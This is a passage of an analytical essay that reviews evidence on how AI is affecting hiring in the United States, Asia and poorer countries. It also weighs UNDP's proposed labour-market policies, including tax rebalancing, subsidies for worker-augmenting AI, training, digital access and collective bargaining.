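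Studies of job postings have produced conflicting results. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), by New York Fed researchers for Liberty Street Economics, tested whether US postings had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. It found that hiring had slowed in general, with little sign of a separate decline due to AI. *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, by Liu, Wang and Yu at the World Bank, found that postings in the half of occupations where AI can more easily replace people fell by an average of 12% relative to the other half. The gap grew from 6% in the first year after ChatGPT's release to 18% by the third.

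The two teams may both be right, because they sorted occupations differently. A group of "exposed" occupations includes some where AI replaces people and some where it makes them more useful, so gains in some could cancel out losses in others. Something similar may happen within firms. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, a Federal Reserve research note, concludes that if AI has badly hurt some occupations, firms have so far made up for it by advertising other jobs. This fits UNDP's expectation that automation and augmentation will happen at the same time. People who trained for jobs that firms no longer advertise could still be worse off.

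White-collar employment as a whole is also below its earlier trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on a November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, but would have 33.4 million if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. As in the payroll data, the shortfall comes mostly from reduced hiring.

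The 1.5 million missing jobs are weak evidence about AI, because the figure is the gap between actual employment and a trend line and so includes every cause that has pushed the two apart. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Their figures on entry-level work are more useful because they compare industries. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while in the broader economy it had barely changed.

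Another approach is to study firms that have adopted AI, as *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) does across 41 countries. The paper separates the effect of higher productivity, which can raise a firm's demand for all kinds of workers, from the effect of AI changing particular workers' tasks. If the first effect is large enough, a firm can automate some junior work and still employ more people. Consistent with this, Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026) reports that over five years, companies adopting AI increased their senior staff by 6.7% and reduced their junior staff by 3%. These numbers alone don't show that AI caused the changes, because growing companies may be more likely to adopt it.

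### Asia and poorer countries

The broadest evidence from outside the United States comes from the IMF's October 2026 outlook for Asia and the Pacific. According to *IMF 아시아 AI 일자리 보고서* (Lee, 2026), IMF economists collected about 40 million online job postings from 19 economies, ranging from low-income to advanced, and compared more and less exposed occupations in the same country, industry and month. Demand in the two groups had moved almost together before ChatGPT, but by April 2026 it had fallen by nearly 10% in the more exposed occupations relative to the others.

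The IMF found that this fall appeared at about the time AI became able to do tasks that take a person an hour, and did not deepen once AI could do a day's work. It concludes that AI is changing jobs more than eliminating them. In *AI reshapes global labor market, opens new paths to entrepreneurship*, the Xinhua reporter Liu (2026) quotes IMF economist Divya Kirti as saying that employers still want people in these jobs, but now look for workers who can use AI to do more.

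This is compatible with the widening gap in the US payroll data, though it sounds more hopeful. If a group of firms that used to hire 100 graduates a year now hires 90, and nobody leaves, it will employ ten fewer graduates after one year than it otherwise would have, and twenty fewer after two. A single 10% drop in hiring can therefore widen the employment gap for several years, even if hiring then stays level.

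The IMF saw no shift among workers in Asia towards less exposed work, and Lee notes that only about 5% change occupation in a year. The roughly 6% of firms that asked for AI skills increased their hiring faster than others. This supports the view that AI augments workers, though these firms may have been more successful anyway.

An average across 19 economies is weak evidence about the poorest of them. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) examined exposure in 135 countries for the ILO and the World Bank, taking into account digital infrastructure and differences in what people do at work. The ILO summarises the result as a risk that developing countries will face disruption before they benefit. AI can assist workers in a poor country only if they have access to it, but it can replace even those without a computer, because their customers or employers can use it instead. UNDP reports that many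 people in Latin America whose jobs could benefit from AI do not use a computer at work.

Data on actual AI use support this. Fan and Nguyen found that in developing economies, AI use is mostly confined to a small group of professionals, and that countries where English is not an official language face an extra barrier. Even wide access might not raise productivity. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) gives the example of M-Pesa, a mobile-money service in East Africa. M-Pesa reduced poverty and helped households get through bad times, but the evidence that it made whole economies more productive is much weaker. An AI adviser might likewise make a farmer better off without giving the country a new source of jobs.

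Losses from AI in poorer countries may be hard to find even where they are large. VoxDev's *The development economics of AI* (2026) points out that data on AI use cover the people who use it, but almost never the workers firms did not hire or the outsourcing contracts clients did not renew. For example, a US insurer that starts answering emails with AI may let its contract with a call centre in Manila lapse. The insurer's own payroll would not change, and recorded AI use in the Philippines might not change either.

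## The policies proposed for labour markets

In the United States, the clearest losses so far have come from firms not hiring young people, but several of the measures in chapter 6 mainly help people who already have a job or have just lost one. UNDP gives most of the chapter's measures only a sentence or two and leaves the details to individual countries.

### Taxes

If a government taxes wages more heavily than software, firms have a reason to automate even when people do the work more cheaply before tax. According to the World Bank, firms in the United States pay less than 5% in tax when they buy automation equipment or software, but paid an average of 25% over the past four decades when they hired people for the same tasks. Suppose a task costs $100 in wages or $110 in software before tax. With tax rates of 25% on wages and 5% on software, the worker costs $125 and the software $115.50.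 At these rates, software can cost up to about 19% more than the worker before tax and still be cheaper after tax (125 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 119).

The UNDP wants governments to rebalance taxes on capital and labour. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) proposes equal marginal tax rates on hiring or training workers and on buying equipment or software. In the example, equal rates would save the job, and the firm would stop spending $110 on work that a person could do for $100.

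But taxing software and labour at equal rates only prevents automation that costs more than the worker. In the earlier example of so-so technology, an employer would still replace a clerk who costs $20 with software that costs $19. To prevent that, a government would have to tax software more heavily than labour, which is close to a robot tax.

UNDP doubts that a robot tax is wise, because taxing a particular technology may hamper innovation in it. Such a tax would also apply to machines that help nurses lift patients, and firms could avoid it by automating with something that doesn't legally count as a robot. UNDP prefers broader taxes on capital income, such as profits and dividends, and thinks they could be efficient and fair. Officials wouldn't need to define a robot, and the revenue could go to people who lose work.

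A capital income tax makes all capital less attractive without favouring augmentation. It treats an AI assistant that helps call centre agents the same as a chatbot that replaces them. A firm that rents a chatbot by the month may also own little capital to tax, and the profit goes to the supplier, often in another country. The tax is therefore probably better at sharing out gains than at changing what employers buy.

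Later in chapter 6, UNDP suggests using taxes to discourage investment in automation that displaces workers. It doesn't explain how officials would identify such investment without running into the problems of a robot tax.

### Research and subsidies

UNDP also wants public money for research on labour-enhancing AI, and subsidies for firms that adopt it. If a firm finds AI that assists workers about as profitable as AI that replaces them, a subsidy could lead it to choose the assistive kind. Developers would then have a reason to build more of it.

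The official who awards the subsidy has to distinguish tools that complement workers' expertise from tools that replace it. Acemoglu and colleagues use three hypothetical tools for aircraft mechanics to show how hard this is. The Automator guides an untrained person through each repair, so the airline no longer needs to pay for expertise. The Assistant suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic, who can then handle harder faults. Liftoff teaches mechanics spacecraft maintenance, a growing field with too few experts. A supplier could describe any of the three as software that helps people do repairs.

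Only Liftoff is close to being good for all workers, because it prepares people for new tasks that hardly anyone does yet. The Assistant helps junior mechanics most, and senior ones may face more competition. Acemoglu and colleagues call technology "expertise-leveling" when it lets less expert workers do what only experts did before, and they class its effect on workers as ambiguous. This ambiguity is a problem for UNDP, which hopes that AI will spread expertise. It matters less in a district with no doctor, because a nurse with an AI tool doesn't take patients from anyone there.

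In *WTF is pro-Worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that the category of pro-worker AI is confused. He points out that education also levels expertise, yet nobody calls universal schooling bad for workers. He would start by identifying something the market fails to price, such as pollution from fossil fuels, and he sees no clear link between such a failure and the proposed policies. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a blog post from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, takes up his critique. It adds that technology's effects on jobs are hard for the federal government to steer because they depend on millions of business decisions.

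Acemoglu and colleagues do identify a market failure. Workers whose knowledge is hard to replace can earn more than they would elsewhere, and managers may automate to capture that extra pay even if this makes the firm less productive. This is a good reason to expect too much automation, but an official can't easily see which purchases are made for this reason. Gans's objection is therefore strong against subsidies for particular tools, but it is weak against tax reform because the gap between 5% and 25% is a measurable bias towards automation.

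A government could instead pay firms to keep staff, whatever tools they use, but it would pay many firms for people they would have kept anyway. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that it is hard to target complementary work "in the abstract", and would start with health care and education, where the state is often the largest customer. Government insurance programmes pay for 43% of US health spending, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools. After a 2009 law introduced incentives and penalties, the share of US hospitals with electronic records rose from about 10% to nearly 100% within a decade. But making hospitals adopt a technology is easier than controlling how it affects their staff. Health care and education are also the sectors where demand is most likely to grow along with productivity, so they are probably still the best places to spend the money.

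### Training and income support

The UNDP recommends vocational courses that keep up with industry's needs and on-the-job training for people whose tasks are changing. Because new jobs may not suit the people who lost the old ones, it also recommends social protection to replace some of their lost income and active labour market policies, such as help with finding work.

On-the-job training doesn't help graduates who can't find a job. The World Bank argues that firms also provide too little of it, because rivals can poach the workers they train, and that firms prefer to teach skills that are useful only to themselves. It suggests tax credits and matching grants. Governments also need to know which skills to pay for. Colombia links data on job vacancies to its public training courses, and in South Africa employers, unions and government set priorities together for each sector. Without such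 information, people may finish a course and find its content out of date, which becomes more likely the faster AI improves.

Most of these measures depend on the worker having an employer. Suppose a man who types letters for people outside a courthouse loses his customers to a chatbot. No firm can claim a grant to retrain him, and he can't collect unemployment insurance because nobody has dismissed him. A cash transfer could help, but the government first has to find out that he needs it. Algorithms could identify poor people from mobile phone data, but the World Bank judges from experience in Bangladesh that this is not yet a solution.

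Governments in developing economies also have little money to spend. UNDP notes that these economies struggle to raise tax revenue above 15% of GDP, a threshold that research associates with benefits for growth and development. A country with a GDP of $1,000 per person that collects 12% in tax would have $120 per person each year for all public spending. Reaching 15% would add $30. Paying a tenth of the population $30 a month would cost $36 a year when averaged over the whole population, more than the entire increase.

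UNDP suggests that AI could help raise revenue by detecting fraud and evasion. This might work for registered companies, but the letter-writer probably earns too little to tax. The proposals for training and income support therefore look weakest in the countries that currently provide the least of them.

### Access and competition

Self-employed farmers have no employer who could use AI to augment or replace them, so what matters is whether they can use it at all. UNDP reports that smallholders in parts of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa already use it to improve yields with fewer resources. Subsidised software, though, would do little for the Latin American workers who could gain from AI but don't use a computer at work.

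UNDP says the move to a complementarity economy may not need much new physical investment, as long as people have electricity and internet access. That is a large condition, since less than half the population of low-income countries had electricity in 2023, according to the World Bank.

In a contribution to UNDP's report, the International Telecommunication Union estimates that mobile broadband covers 96% of the world's people, but 32% do not use the internet. Cost is one reason. The World Bank says a typical smartphone costs about 60% of a month's income in low-income countries, compared with 4% in high-income countries. When Kenya removed its 16% value added tax on handsets, purchases more than tripled. Giving phones away may work less well. In a trial in Tanzania, free smartphones raised household consumption, but most of the women who received them had sold or lost them within a year.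 Payment can be another obstacle. Many AI platforms require a bank card to buy access for building applications, but only 8.5% of people in low-income countries have a debit card.

UNDP proposes shared computing facilities, open models and public datasets for local firms that want to build AI tools. It also supports digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems for proving identity, making payments and exchanging data. In India, AI uses data from these systems to help farmers get insurance and subsidies in their own languages. UNDP acknowledges that there is still limited research on how much this infrastructure helps AI, and how much AI helps the infrastructure.

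Competition policy is meant to stop a few suppliers from keeping most of the gains. Acemoglu and colleagues hope it will also change what developers build. Start-ups tend to make products that a large technology company might buy, so if large companies profit from automation, start-ups will pursue it too. More competition could leave room for other products, although the new firms might instead compete to sell cheaper automation.

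Better access to AI and the internet helps people who work for themselves, but it doesn't make employers more likely to choose augmentation. A bank that wants to replace its clerks also benefits from cheap AI and fast internet.

### Giving workers a say

UNDP's other proposal is to give workers more influence through collective bargaining and social dialogue, which includes negotiation, consultation and exchanges of information. This could affect how people work with AI as well as whether they keep their jobs.

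Uma Rani and Morgan Williams of the ILO contributed a case study of algorithmic management in car factories. Electronic instructions tell each worker what to do next, automated vehicles help set the pace, and sensors make it possible to trace mistakes to individuals. Some workers have to watch several screens while doing physical tasks. After a mistake, the system often makes workers repeat a whole segment of the process, which can disrupt the line. Rani and Williams argue that the pressure and multitasking can cause the errors the system is supposed to prevent. This is plausible, but they give no error rates to support it. They want workers to negotiate the pace of work and how managers measure performance.

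UNDP also favours letting employees opt in to monitoring, but consent means little if they could lose their jobs for refusing. Acemoglu and colleagues describe software that Teleperformance, a large call-centre contractor, uses in Colombia to watch employees through cameras in their homes. It logs them as idle if they don't touch the keyboard or mouse for a set time, and sends managers screenshots when it detects someone eating at the desk. A union can refuse monitoring more safely than an individual can. An agreement at the delivery company UPS in the United States, for example, rules out cameras that face the driver.

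Virginia Doellgast and colleagues at Cornell University studied agreements like this one for the ILO, and summarise them in UNDP's report:

- In South Korea, unions at KB Bank reversed the layoffs of subcontracted call-centre workers that had accompanied greater use of chatbots.
- Deutsche Telekom in Germany agreed to use automation first to reduce subcontracting, and to train its own affected employees for new jobs.
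- In Las Vegas, a union changed an app that dictated the order in which housekeepers cleaned hotel rooms, which gave them back some control over their work.

The first two cases show that protecting one group of workers can leave another worse off. Deutsche Telekom's employees are safer because subcontractors lose work first, and the people who needed help at KB Bank were subcontractors.

Workers who label data for AI companies are in an even weaker position. The World Bank reports that gig workers in Kenya earned as little as $1.32 to $2.00 an hour for this work in 2023, when the minimum wage was about $1.20. Kenyan data workers and content moderators have taken the contractor Sama and its clients to court over alleged exploitation, union busting and illegal dismissals. In 2023, workers formed a union that covers several contractors. Doellgast and colleagues don't report any pay rise as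 a result, and a client that dislikes the union could move the work abroad.

Researchers who studied cases of social dialogue found three conditions that helped it succeed. Laws or agreements made it harder for employers to avoid their obligations by dismissing workers or outsourcing their work. Workers had institutions and resources for acting together, such as works councils and rights to take part in decisions. Unions also included the workers with the least secure jobs. These conditions are plausible, but workers won something in most of the cases. Without more failures for comparison, it is hard to know how much each condition mattered.

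The World Bank would probably object to the condition about dismissals. It warns that rules which make hiring and firing expensive encourage firms to use AI instead of people, and it wants governments to reform them. Each argument may be right about different workers. Protection against dismissal gives a firm a reason to retrain its current staff, but also makes it more cautious about hiring. Since AI seems to be reducing hiring more than it is causing layoffs, strict dismissal rules could protect the wrong people. Agreements on retraining, surveillance or the pace of work carry less of this risk.

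### Costs, order and responsibility

UNDP doesn't estimate the cost of these policies, rank them or say which ministry should lead. It describes them as directions for countries to adapt. This is reasonable for a global report, but a finance minister who can afford only one of broadband, retraining or a payroll tax cut won't learn from it which to choose.

The World Bank proposes a more definite sequence, in which countries adopt existing AI tools, adapt them to local needs, and only later advance towards building frontier models. It advises most poorer countries to start with electricity, internet access, affordable devices, basic skills and simpler rules for businesses, and to leave local computing and specialised AI skills until later. It also warns that neglecting one area can sharply reduce the return on another, as when a country builds data centres but has nobody trained to run them.

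The World Bank's table of priorities includes subsidised retraining for vulnerable workers only at the second stage and omits collective bargaining. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) helps to explain this order. It estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. It also estimates that 16.2% of jobs in developing economies could become meaningfully more productive. If these estimates are right, access should come first. But a country that relies on outsourcing can lose work when its foreign clients adopt AI, so it may need income support sooner than the sequence implies.

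Acemoglu and colleagues list nine policy directions for the United States, two of which UNDP barely discusses. One is to loosen occupational licensing. If AI lets nurses diagnose more conditions but the law reserves diagnosis for doctors, the nurses' new ability won't lead to new work. The other is to give workers rights over the expertise that firms use to train AI. This would matter to people like the best agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' call-centre study, who gained the least from the AI assistant even though their expertise was the most useful for training it.

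### What UNDP and governments have done since

UNDP has taken up the proposals on access more than those on taxes or bargaining. In an article from February 2026, it cites the 2025 report for the idea that institutions, incentives and investment shape what AI does, and describes an "AI Sprint" in more than 50 countries that helps governments choose uses for AI and assess whether they are ready for them. Other projects cover data in neglected languages, digital public infrastructure and the skills of public officials. UNDP mentions no programme on labour taxes, collective bargaining or pay for data workers. Labour standards are mainly the ILO's responsibility, which may partly explain the gap.

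UNDP was still promoting the report in April 2026, when its office in Kyrgyzstan published a summary of what AI means for that country. The next Human Development Report, released on 1 December 2026, is about people and nature, and UNDP's summary of it doesn't mention AI or work.

There is little sign that any government has changed a tax, a labour law or a training programme because of the 2025 report. More than 80 countries did have national AI strategies by June 2026, according to the World Bank, but Rwanda was the only one of 25 low-income countries with one. The World Bank now advises developing countries not to tax hiring more heavily than AI software, much as UNDP did. The two organisations may agree because both relied on Acemoğlu and Johnson, the source of the World Bank's US tax figures.
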